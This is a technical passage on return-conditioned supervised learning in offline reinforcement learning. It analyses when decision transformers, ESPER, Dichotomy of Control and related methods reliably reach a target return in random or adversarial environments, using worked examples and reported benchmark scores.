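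A policy that takes its own history as input has more information, because the history shows which steps belong to the same episode, but it can still miss the target. Zhou and colleagues give a two-step example in which action A always gives a reward of 0 and action B a reward of 1. The data contain two episodes, A then B and B then A, each with a return of 1. Taking B twice would give a return of 2, but neither episode has that return. Zhou and colleagues assume that a decision transformer treats an unfamiliar target return as a mixture of familiar ones. Under this assumption, when asked for 2, it starts with A about half the time and cannot reach 2 in those episodes.

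When asked for a return of 1, the same policy always achieves it exactly. If it starts with A, its return-to-go is still 1, so it takes B. If it starts with B, its return-to-go drops to 0, so it takes A. The inability to stitch restricts the range of returns a user can ask for, but it doesn't make the policy inaccurate within that range.

Neural networks sometimes respond sensibly to requests outside their data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether this is enough for stitching. They added a wall to the point-steering task. Some recorded episodes went up from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others went from the left side to the goal. To reach the goal from the starting area, an agent has to follow the first kind of path until it meets the second, then switch to it.

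The small network of Emmons and colleagues, which reads only the current state and the target, did almost as well here as conventional methods. The decision transformer failed completely because it also reads the history, and every recorded episode with a matching history continued upwards. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added episodes that moved right from the starting area, the small network failed as well. Its earlier success had little to do with the target, because it had only imitated the usual action in the starting area, which happened to lead to the correct place.

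### Compared with dynamic programming and selective imitation

Most conventional offline methods use dynamic programming. They estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, and repeat this update until the estimates stop changing. In the task with two branches, such a method needs only data showing that the good action on the better branch gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated, not a complete episode with ten good choices in a row.

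Dynamic programming also works when outcomes are random, because it averages over the possible next states. The user doesn't have to supply a target return. Its guarantees require the data to cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, but no trajectory in the data has to achieve the best return.

The standard guarantees for learning value estimates require a network that can represent the result of updating any estimate it might hold. Theorists call this condition Bellman completeness, and a larger network doesn't necessarily satisfy it. A return-conditioned policy needs only a network that can represent the right actions.

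Zhou and colleagues constructed a family of deterministic tasks in which this difference matters. A return-conditioned network with 16 hidden units is large enough for any number of states, whereas a value network must grow in proportion to that number. In simulations with up to 483 states, the 16-unit policy achieved the best possible return at every size, while Q-learning, a standard form of dynamic programming, never did, even with 640 units. The conditions favoured the return-conditioned policy, though, because the best policy had produced three quarters of the recordings and the researchers supplied the exact optimal return as the target.

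A simpler alternative is to imitate only the few per cent of episodes with the highest returns, without any target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this method, with the threshold for the top group in place of the target return. Coverage now means the share of episodes at or above the threshold, which is easier to achieve than coverage of an exact target. However, selective imitation produces only one policy and discards most of the data, whereas a return-conditioned policy can also learn how the environment works from poor episodes. The bound also doesn't limit overshoot, so a user who keeps all episodes above 50 may get a return of 90.

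Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the approaches on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded episodes for offline reinforcement learning. Methods based on dynamic programming did best on most datasets. The gap was widest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and the recordings come from erratic wandering. Yang and Zhang list scores of 4.3 for the decision transformer and 71.2 for implicit Q-learning in a medium-sized maze, and 65.6 and 87.5 in the smallest one. The poor results come from returns missing from the data and the need for stitching, not from chance.

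Return-conditioned policies did well when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and the decision transformer even beat implicit Q-learning. The demonstrations were good but not optimal, and they covered few states, which made some of the conventional methods unstable. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, dynamic programming did equally well.

All these comparisons report the best average return after tuning, including the choice of target, so they don't measure accuracy at moderate targets.

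### Attempts to weaken the conditions

If no episode in the data achieves a given return, a program can try to generate episodes that do. Zhou and colleagues train one network to predict the environment's responses and another to imitate the behaviour policy. They run the two together to produce artificial episodes, keep those with a higher predicted return than any real episode, and train a return-conditioned policy on them. Because the imitating network chooses each action from the current state, an artificial episode can begin like one real episode and end like another.

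One test of the new method used a maze where half the recordings reached the goal by a detour and the other half followed the start of the direct route but stopped partway. The new method averaged a return of 91.5, compared with 71.8 for the best recording and an average of 57.2 for a decision transformer trained on the original data. In three tasks with a simulated robot arm, each recording showed either the first or the second half of the job. The decision transformer never completed a task, while the new method succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts. Plain imitation with a strong network also had to join the two halves to succeed, and it managed 61% on the task where the new method reached 68%. Training a return-conditioned policy on the selected episodes therefore added little on that task, but it raised the success rate from 7% to 48% on another.

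The artificial episodes have the same distribution of returns as the behaviour policy, apart from errors in the model. In the task with two branches, a return above 10 would still take about ten billion attempts, although simulated attempts are easier to collect. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem. In those environments, keeping only the episodes with the highest predicted returns would select lucky ones.

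In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the target at each step to the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from the previous target. In the example with actions A and B, this target is 1 at both steps. The policy starts with either action, since both led to a return of 1, and then always takes B. It averages 1.5 points, whereas the ordinary policy with a target of 1 always collects 1.

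Liu and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as any ordinary one that subtracts rewards from a return in the data. They also prove that a version looking several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. The amount of data needed grows at the same fourth-root rate, which they attribute to a limitation of their analysis.

In practice, the gains depend on the network. Liu and colleagues first used a small network like that of Emmons and colleagues. Its average score over nine sets of robot recordings was 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets and 66.9 with the new method. With a decision transformer, the average rose only from 74.7 to 76.4. In medium-sized AntMaze tasks, the small network scored below 1 with either method.

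This change doesn't help a user who wants a particular return. The ordinary policy takes A after it has collected its 1 point because subtracting that reward lowers its target. Liu and colleagues' policy has no target to subtract from, and it keeps choosing actions to maximize its return.

The guarantee also requires that outcomes not depend on luck. In the gambling game, the highest recorded return is 5, so the policy would always take the big gamble and average −5. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for random environments, but it only limits how far the learned policy falls below the version trained on unlimited data, which in this game also takes the big gamble every time.

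## Conditioning on average returns of chance-independent groups of episodes

No target makes the policy reliable in the gambling game, because the winning small gambles have the same label as the safe episodes. Paster and colleagues therefore change the labels, using a method called ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations). ESPER sorts the recorded episodes into groups so that an episode's group carries no information about how its chance events turned out, then labels each episode with its group's average return.

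### When a policy reaches its goal every time

The method rests on a theorem about labels in general. Let $I(\tau)$ be any label that a program can compute from a recorded episode $\tau$, such as its return or the number of its group. A policy trained on these labels and asked for $z$ imitates the actions in the episodes labelled $z$. Let $h_t$ be everything that happened up to and including state $s_t$, and let $P_D$ stand for probabilities in the training data. Theorem 2.1 of Paster and colleagues states that the policy achieves $z$ in every episode if and only if, at every step,

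$$P_D(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, I(\tau) = z) = P_D(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary prediction of the next state, and the left-hand side is the prediction given that the episode will also have the label $z$. If the two are equal for every $z$, the label is an environment-invariant statistic. The return in the gambling game is not one, because an agent that takes the small gamble wins half the time, but it is certain to have won if we also know that the return was 1.

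To prove that the condition is sufficient, write the probability that the trained policy produces a particular episode as a product of action probabilities and next-state probabilities. The action probabilities are those of the episodes labelled $z$, because the policy imitates them. The next-state probabilities come from the environment, but under the condition they too are the same as in the episodes labelled $z$. So

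$$P_{\pi_z}(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_t P_D(a_t \mid h_t, z)\,P_D(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z) = P_D(\tau \mid s_0, z).$$

The policy reproduces the recorded mixture of episodes labelled $z$, and every episode in that mixture has the label $z$.

The proof of the other direction starts from a policy that always achieves $z$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\,\frac{P(z \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1})}{P(z \mid h_t, a_t)}.$$

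The last step of the proof swaps the trained policy and the behaviour policy without justification. If success is certain whatever the next state, both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the condition follows. But success is certain only for the trained policy, and the theorem's condition concerns the data, in which the behaviour policy may often have missed $z$.

A small example shows that this direction can fail. After the first step, chance puts the agent in a red or a blue room with equal probability. In both rooms, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. The behaviour policy took the left door 90% of the time in the red room and 10% of the time in the blue room. Therefore, 90% of the episodes with a return of 1 went through the red room, so knowing the return changes the prediction of the room. Yet a policy asked for a return of 1 takes the left door in both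 rooms and always achieves that return.

Such a policy fails only if chance can take it to a state from which no recorded episode reached $z$. The theorem's condition is stricter than that, but this doesn't affect ESPER, which only needs the condition to be sufficient. Yang and colleagues had already published a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

### Average returns as targets

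ESPER replaces each group's number with the group's average return so that users can ask for points. If the groups are independent of chance, a policy asked for one group reproduces that group's mixture of episodes, so its expected return is the group's average.

Grouping by action works in the gambling game, because the choice of action has no influence on whether a gamble wins:

| Group | Recorded returns | Label | Average return at this target |
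|---|---|---|---|
| Big gamble | 5 (100 times), −15 (100 times) | −5 | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 (100 times), −6 (100 times) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Safe action | 1 (200 times) | 1 | 1 |

The lucky small gambles are now labelled −2.5, so they no longer affect what the policy does at a target of 1. The policy takes the safe action every time and averages a return of 1, whereas the policy trained on raw returns averaged −0.17.

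The mean return equals the target at all three targets, but the returns of individual episodes can differ from it. When a user asks for −5, the policy takes the big gamble, and every episode misses the target by 10 points. Average labels make the target an accurate forecast of the mean return, but they can't make it accurate for each episode when the outcome depends on chance.

Average labels also change which targets make sense. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice with decision transformers as setting the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return. With average labels, the highest target in the training data is the highest group average. In the gambling game this is 1, and training doesn't determine what the network does at a target of 5.

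The slot machine with two arms had no target at which a perfect learner always chose the good arm, but grouping episodes by arm creates one. All 100 pulls of the good arm are labeled with their average return of 0.9, and all 900 pulls of the poor arm with their average of 0.1. A perfect learner asked for 0.9 then always chooses the good arm, even though no episode returned 0.9.

In longer games, grouping by single actions would produce too many groups. It is more natural to group episodes by player. In 2048, who is playing doesn't affect which tile appears after a given move, and the average return of a player's games is that player's expected return. Each game in the 2048 data would then be labeled roughly 0.3 or 0.8, depending on which of the two players produced it, instead of 0 for a loss or 1 for a win. Recordings often don't identify the player, though, so ESPER has to find the groups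 itself.

### How ESPER finds the groups

In the first of its three phases, ESPER trains three networks together. A grouping network with parameters $\theta$ reads a whole episode and assigns it to a group $I$. An action predictor $p_\omega$ predicts the agent's actions from the situation and the group. A dynamics model $p_\phi$ predicts the environment's next state after an action, and can use the group to do so. It is trained as the grouping network's adversary.

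The adversary minimizes its prediction loss,

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, I),$$

while the grouping network and the action predictor minimize

$$L(\theta, \omega) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p_\omega(a_t \mid h_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, I)\Big].$$

The weights $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ balance the two terms. The second term is the adversary's loss with the sign reversed, so the grouping loss falls when the adversary predicts badly. If the grouping network put winning and losing gambles into different groups, the adversary could predict the result from the group, and the grouping loss would rise. At most, the grouping network can make the adversary predict as badly as it would without the group. The group then adds nothing to the prediction of the next state, which is the condition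 in Theorem 2.1.

A single group containing every episode would also satisfy that condition, but it would be useless because all episodes would get the same label. The first term prevents this by rewarding groups that help to predict the agent's actions.

For the gambling game, we can calculate both losses in bits per episode, assuming that the predictors are perfect and both weights are 1.

| Grouping | Action predictor's loss | Adversary's loss | Grouping loss |
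|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| By return | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| By action and result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By action | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The adversary's loss can't exceed 0.67, because two thirds of the episodes are gambles and the result of each carries one bit of information. Grouping by action reaches this maximum and makes the actions fully predictable, so it has the lowest loss for any positive weights.

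In the second phase, a network $f_\psi$ learns the average return of each group by minimizing the squared error

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - f_\psi(I))^2\big].$$

The best constant prediction under squared error is the mean, so lucky and unlucky returns in the same group cancel out.

The third phase is ordinary return-conditioned training with the average in place of the return:

$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, f_\psi(I)).$$

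The policy can be a decision transformer or a smaller network. At run time, the user enters a target, and the policy runs without the grouping network or the adversary.

### The 2022 results

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning on the three tasks they had built to contain chance. These are the best average returns, rounded to one decimal:

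| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Gambling has only three actions, so a correct grouping solves it completely.

In Connect Four, the adversary stops ESPER from grouping the lucky wins in the rightmost column separately, because membership in that group would reveal the opponent's next move. The wins therefore share a label with the failed attempts. If filling the column works in a fifth of games, and a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the average is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so conditioning on a high return does not favor this strategy. ESPER won nearly every game.

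The paper's two conflicting figures for the return-conditioned agent in this game come from different networks. The decision transformer reached 0.8, while a plain network conditioned on the same raw returns reached 0.24 (reported in the appendix). If a loss counts −1 and ties are rare, these figures correspond to winning about 90% and 62% of games. Lucky labels therefore hurt the plain network much more than the decision transformer, whose performance in this game dropped only modestly.

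In 2048, the hardest of the three tasks, ESPER also beat conservative Q-learning. Its win rate equalled that of the better of the two recorded players, as one would expect if ESPER had separated their games.

In all three tasks, the average return followed the target more closely with ESPER than with raw returns. But the tasks suit the method. Their states and actions are discrete, and in the two board games the recordings came from players with clearly different styles. Each episode also has at most one nonzero reward, so the program rarely has to subtract anything from the target.

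Subtracting received rewards from the target becomes a problem when rewards arrive throughout an episode. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and later steps give none. The group's average return-to-go is 5 at the start and 0 afterwards. If the agent receives 10, the usual procedure lowers the target from 5 to −5, a label that never occurred in training. The program has to either keep the target constant or subtract the expected reward of 5 rather than the reward received. Either way, the agent no longer adjusts to its own luck. If it is asked for 50 points and has a lucky start, it will continue as before and overshoot, whereas an agent with an ordinary return-to-go could slow down.

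Later evidence is mixed on how much chance hurts decision transformers in practice. In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) simulated a mobile network in which an agent decides how readily phones connect to three base stations. They trained a decision transformer and conservative Q-learning on 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. When the phones' users moved within small areas, the decision transformer scored 95.1 and conservative Q-learning 94.6, where 100 is the expert's average. When the users moved freely, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by luck, and the decision transformer's score fell to 81.5 and conservative Q-learning's to 84.8.

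Helson and colleagues conclude that conservative Q-learning is more robust, but with 30 test episodes and a standard deviation of around 50 points, a difference of 3 points could easily be chance. Helson and colleagues describe ESPER but didn't test it. They also reverse the results of the earlier comparison by Paster and colleagues, in which the decision transformer beat conservative Q-learning in Connect Four and lost to it in 2048.

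### What can go wrong with the groups

ESPER needs a good dynamics model because that model, the adversary, is the only check on whether a grouping reveals chance events. If the adversary in the gambling game hasn't learned to use the group in its predictions, its loss is 0.67 bits even when the groups separate wins from losses. Training then doesn't push the grouping network toward grouping by action alone, and winning small gambles may again be labeled 1, which is the fault ESPER was designed to remove. Predicting the next state is easy in Connect Four, but predicting it from a car's camera is a large research problem.

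*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* presents UNREST, a method that does not use a separate dynamics model. UNREST estimates the conditional mutual information between transitions and returns, which measures how much knowing the return improves the prediction of the next state. This quantity is zero exactly when the return satisfies the condition in Theorem 2.1, so the estimate measures how far each part of a drive departs from that condition.

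Training against an adversary can also be unstable because each network's loss depends on what the other has learned. The grouping network may encode the result of a gamble in one way, change the encoding once the adversary has learned it, and then change it again. A low grouping loss at one point in training therefore doesn't prove that the groups are independent of chance, because the adversary may not have learned the current encoding yet.

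Even perfect training may not produce the groups a user needs, because several groupings can have the same loss. Consider the two rooms again, but let the left door pay 10 in the red room and the right door pay 10 in the blue room. The other doors pay nothing, and the behaviour policy chose at random. There are two ways to form two groups that are independent of the room and make the agent's choice predictable:

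| Grouping | Group 1 | Average | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By door | red–left, blue–left | 5 | red–right, blue–right | 5 |
| By success | red–left, blue–right | 10 | red–right, blue–left | 0 |

ESPER's grouping loss is the same for both groupings. If ESPER groups by door, every episode gets the label 5 and no target return produces the best policy. A policy trained on raw returns would collect 10 every time, so relabeling can make performance worse in this environment.

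Sorting episodes by the policy that produced them is generally ambiguous in this way. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) treats each episode as a point in a graph and connects two episodes if no single deterministic policy could have produced both. Finding $k$ groups then means colouring the points with $k$ colours so that connected points have different colours. Such a colouring is often not unique, and the task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. In the example, episodes from different rooms are never connected, so the graph does not determine how to pair them.

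Hu and colleagues still recovered meaningful groups from standard robot recordings. Their main algorithm alternates between training one imitator per group and moving each episode to the imitator most likely to have produced it. It needs no adversary or dynamics model. The basic version was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They measured how well the groups matched the true sources, but did not measure how well a policy trained on the groups would achieve a target return.

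ESPER also can't correct for hidden knowledge in the data. In the example with the prize and the frog, the expert always found the prize. Knowing an episode's group can't improve a prediction that is already certain, so any grouping satisfies the condition, and the trained policy still opens a random box. The theorem assumes that the policy will face the same next-state probabilities as in the data, and this assumption fails if the recorded player could see more than the policy can.

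### Successors that average without an adversary or plan for the worst case

Hiding the return from the network that forms the groups can remove the need for an adversary. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) introduces L-MAP, which sorts short sequences of actions into a limited set of codes. When the return was part of the input, the same actions in the same state could get different codes because one attempt had been lucky, and a planner would then prefer the lucky code. L-MAP therefore masks out the return and chooses the code from the state and the actions. It then samples several possible continuations for each code and averages over them.

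In simulated robot tasks with random dynamics, L-MAP consistently outperformed conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. It searches for the highest expected return, so the user can't ask for a moderate one. The results support forming groups without looking at the outcome, but the experiments didn't test whether such groups help a policy achieve the return it is asked for.

Other successors deal with opponents. ESPER treats an opponent's moves as chance and averages over them, so its labels are correct only if the next opponent plays like the recorded ones. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the opponent changes. They trained agents on a mixture of weak and strong Connect Four games, always asked the agents for a win, and varied how often the opponent played the best move instead of a random one. A win counts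 as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Opponent's share of best moves | Decision transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ESPER beat the decision transformer at every level, which independently confirms that conditioning on average returns helps. But it missed the target return of 1 by 0.56 even against the weakest opponent, whereas its record in the 2022 version of the game was nearly perfect.

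The same group tested ESPER on simulated robots while a second player disturbed their movements. They report each method's return against the worst of eight such players. On HalfCheetah, ESPER's return was 14% to 40% higher than the decision transformer's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 40% to 79% lower, although the decision transformer's results there varied widely between training runs. Each method was evaluated at its best target, so these results don't show how closely either method's return matched its target.

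Tang and colleagues' method, ARDT, labels each action with the return it would bring against the opponent's most damaging reply in the data, assuming good play afterwards. It learns this label with expectile regression, a form of squared error that penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. If an action returned 10 or 0 equally often depending on the opponent's reply, the learned label is $10\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the label is the average, 5, as in ESPER. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it is 0.1, close to the worst case.

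With worst-case labels, the target becomes an approximate lower limit on the return, and the agent may exceed it against a weak opponent. These labels can also make the agent too cautious. Against a Connect Four opponent that played randomly half the time, $\alpha = 0.01$ did worse than a less extreme setting.

ARDT assumes that the opponent is the only source of randomness. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) uses a two-stage game to show that the original problem recurs when the environment is random too. One first action always leads to a payoff of 8. A second action leads, after the opponent's best reply, to a state worth 5 with probability 90% and to a state worth 15 with probability 10%. The second action's expected payoff is $0.9 \cdot 5 + 0.1 \cdot 15 = 6$, but ARDT can assign it the rare payoff of 15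 and choose it over the certain 8.

Their method, CART, averages over chance, then takes the worst case over the opponent's replies, so it labels the two actions 6 and 8. It had the highest average worst-case return over five small games of this kind. The comparison included the decision transformer and ARDT but not ESPER. The training data contained every possible episode, so the results don't show how well CART would estimate these labels from incomplete recordings.

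## Removing information about chance from a learned description of the future

ESPER gives its policy a single number, the average return of a group of episodes. Dichotomy of Control, a related method developed by Yang and colleagues, instead gives its policy a vector $z$ that describes what the agent will do during the episode but contains no information about how chance events will turn out. A separate network predicts the average return for each $z$, so a user can still choose $z$ by its predicted return.

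### The constraint

A network called the encoder reads a recorded episode $\tau$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$, from which the program draws $z$. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from $z$ and the history $h_t$, which includes the current state. Its loss is

$$L(\pi, q) = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z).$$

With no further restriction, $z$ could contain the episode's return, and the policy would copy lucky gambles as before. Yang and colleagues therefore require, at every step and for every history and action in the data, that

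$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, so the constraint means that $z$ must not help predict the next reward or state once the history and action are known. In the gambling game, $z$ may indicate that the agent takes the small gamble, but not that the gamble wins. As in ESPER, the action-prediction loss rules out a $z$ that carries no information.

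### How training enforces it

To estimate how much $z$ reveals about chance, Yang and colleagues train another network, $f$, which scores how well a reward and next state fit a given $z$, history and action. The estimate is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big[f(r_t, s_{t+1}, z, h_t, a_t) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\, e^{f(\tilde r, \tilde s, z, h_t, a_t)}\Big],$$

where $\rho$ draws a reward $\tilde r$ and a state $\tilde s$ at random from the whole dataset. The loss is contrastive, meaning that $f$ does well by giving the real outcome a higher score than random ones. The network $f$ maximizes $J$, while the encoder and the policy minimize $L + \beta J$.

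Suppose a gamble wins half the time, the random draws are also half wins and half losses, and $z$ reveals the result. If $f$ gives the real result a score of $c$ and the other result 0, then $J = c - \log\frac{e^c + 1}{2}$. As $c$ grows, $J$ approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, or one bit. If $z$ doesn't reveal the result, no $f$ can make $J$ greater than 0. The encoder can therefore reduce its loss by leaving the result out of $z$.

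This is still training against an adversary, so ESPER's problems with unstable or poorly trained adversaries remain. Since $\beta$ is finite (1 in all the experiments), the encoder may also keep some information about chance if that information helps enough to predict actions.

Dichotomy of Control may do better than ESPER when several groupings satisfy the constraint. In the example with the red and blue rooms, nothing in ESPER favored grouping episodes by success over grouping them by door. In Dichotomy of Control's training algorithm, the loss for predicting returns also adjusts the encoder. Grouping by success predicts every return exactly, while grouping by door leaves an average squared error of 25, so training should lead the encoder to group by success.

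### Why the predicted return is correct

The main step is a lemma: episodes labelled $z$ in the data have the same distribution as episodes that the policy produces when given $z$. The proof extends the argument for ESPER's theorem to rewards. The probability of a recorded episode labelled $z$ is

$$P_D(\tau \mid z) = \prod_t P_D(a_t \mid h_t, z)\; P_D(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z).$$

A perfectly trained policy reproduces the first factor, and the constraint makes the second equal to the environment's own probabilities. The product is therefore also the probability that the policy produces $\tau$.

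The proof requires the constraint to hold jointly for the reward and the next state. Two separate constraints would allow a $z$ that reveals whether a good reward comes with a good next state, without revealing either one alone. The contrastive loss accounts for this because $f$ scores the reward and next state together.

Let $V(z)$ be the average return of the recorded episodes labelled $z$. Because the two distributions are equal, their average returns are too, so

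$$V(z) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return of the policy given } z].$$

This is the consistency theorem. It holds for every $z$ that occurs in the data, whether its return is high or low. Besides the constraint, it has two assumptions:

- **The data follow the environment's probabilities.** This fails in the example with the prize and the frog, where the expert knew more than the policy does, so the predicted return is wrong there.
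- **The policy and $V$ fit the data perfectly.** With limited data or an imperfect network, the theorem gives no bound on the error.

Yang and colleagues prove a second version for policies that read only the current state, in environments where rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. This version guarantees the average return but not the distribution of returns. For example, an agent might choose to earn 0 or 1 point at each of two steps, with all four possible episodes equally common in the data. The encoder could give one label to the episodes 0–1 and 1–0 and another to 0–0 and 1–1.

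A policy that reads the history and receives the first label always earns 1 point. A policy that reads only the current state chooses at random at both steps, because each action occurs equally often there. It averages 1 point, as predicted, but half its episodes return 0 or 2. Yang and colleagues used a task of this form, without the rewards, as their counterexample to the earlier version of ESPER's theorem.

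### Choosing z for a target return

Yang and colleagues' procedure at run time looks for the highest return:

1. A network called the prior, which has learned how $z$ is distributed in the data, supplies $K$ random values $z_1, \dots, z_K$.
2. The network $V$ predicts the average return for each one.
3. The program gives the policy the $z_k$ with the highest prediction.

A small adaptation, which Yang and colleagues neither propose nor test, would let a user ask for a moderate return $g$. The program would choose

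$$z^* = \arg\min_{z_k} |V(z_k) - g|.$$

Under the theorem's assumptions, the error in the mean then equals the gap between $V(z^*)$ and $g$. A larger $K$ reduces this gap only if the data contain behaviour with an average return near the target. In the slot-machine example with $p = 0.1$, the two useful values of $z$ stand for the two arms, with predicted returns of 0.9 and 0.1. If a user asks for 0.5, the average return would be off by 0.4 with either value. The program could achieve an average of 0.5 by choosing each value with probability one half.

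Aiming for a moderate return may also reduce the overestimation that comes from choosing the $z$ with the highest predicted return. Suppose 100 values of $z$ all have a true average return of 5, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will typically be about 7.5, but the policy will still average 5. If the user asks for 5, the chosen prediction will be close to 5 and correct. A user who asks for 7.5 will get an average of 5, the same as one who asks for the maximum.

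In the theorem, $z$ stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent has no return-to-go and doesn't aim for less reward after a lucky start. In most of Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, $z$ describes only the next 20 steps, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to those experiments.

### Two objections to ESPER

Yang and colleagues criticize ESPER for ignoring random rewards. ESPER's adversary predicts only the next state, so if a gamble's result affects the reward but not the state, the adversary can't detect that a group contains only trajectories that won. The criticism is valid if the grouping network reads the rewards, but the problem is easy to fix by having the adversary predict the reward too.

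They also object that ESPER blends different behaviours that have the same average return. This blending doesn't affect the policy's average return. If neither group of behaviours contains information about chance, their shared label doesn't either, so the policy still averages the return the user asked for.

Blending behaviours that have the same average return can increase the per-episode error, though. Suppose the agent flips a coin for 10 points or nothing in half the episodes and takes a guaranteed 5 points in the other half. ESPER labels all of these episodes 5. When asked for 5, its policy flips the coin half the time and misses the target by 2.5 points on average, whereas always taking the guaranteed points would hit it every time. Dichotomy of Control can give the two behaviours different values of $z$, but $V$ predicts 5 for both, so the program has no basis for choosing the guaranteed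 points unless it also learns how much returns vary.

Blending can be dangerous when actions are continuous. If one group steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a network that minimizes squared error will steer straight at the obstacle. A separate $z$ for each behaviour avoids this, so the objection is strongest in robotics and driving.

### Why not just compress the description?

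A common way to limit what $z$ contains is to train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a short random description. Instead of $J$, its loss includes a penalty for making $q(z \mid \tau)$ different from the prior $p(z \mid s_0)$, which knows only the starting state:

$$L(\pi, q) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_0))\big].$$

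$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Yang and colleagues object that this penalty limits all information about the future, not only information about chance. If $\beta$ is large, $z$ can't describe enough different behaviours, and if $\beta$ is small, $z$ can still contain information about chance.

In theory the contrast is less sharp. With the best possible prior, the average penalty equals the total information that $z$ contains about the episode. This is the sum of its information about actions, $A = \sum_t I(a_t; z \mid h_t)$, and its information about chance, $C = \sum_t I(r_t, s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t)$. A perfect policy's imitation loss is a constant minus $A$. The total losses are therefore

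$$\text{VAE: } \text{const} - (1 - \beta)A + \beta C, \qquad \text{Dichotomy of Control: } \text{const} - A + \beta C.$$

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the VAE's loss also rewards information about actions and penalizes information about chance. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is equivalent to the loss of Dichotomy of Control with $\beta = 1$. A perfect learner would remove all information about chance from $z$ in both cases, because $z$ can always describe the behaviour policy's random choices, which are independent of chance in the environment. Once $\beta$ reaches 1, describing actions no longer lowers the VAE's loss.

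Real networks learn imperfectly, and a very small $\beta$ puts little pressure on them to remove information about chance. Yang and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for the VAE. Only 0.1 rewards information about actions, which may explain why the VAE's results depended so much on $\beta$. A value near 0.5 would have been a fairer test.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used compression with $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01. Its method learns one description of the agent's behaviour and another of how the world responds, each with at most 16 possible values. At every step, the program simulates all combinations of these values and chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case return.

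Yang and colleagues argue that these descriptions still contain information about chance events that the agent can't reproduce. That is likely with such small penalties, but the search limits the harm. If a behaviour works only when the car ahead keeps moving, the program also simulates that behaviour with the car braking and predicts a crash.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simple driving task. In half the episodes, the car ahead brakes hard at the last moment. The agent earns points for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

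| Driver | Average return | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, best recorded driver's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

The decision transformer fell almost 10 points short when its target was the best recorded driver's average return, even though the data contained examples of how to achieve that average. It never crashed, but it drove too cautiously when the road was clear. A good driver collects more than the average on a clear road and less behind a braking car, so the average is the wrong target for either kind of episode.

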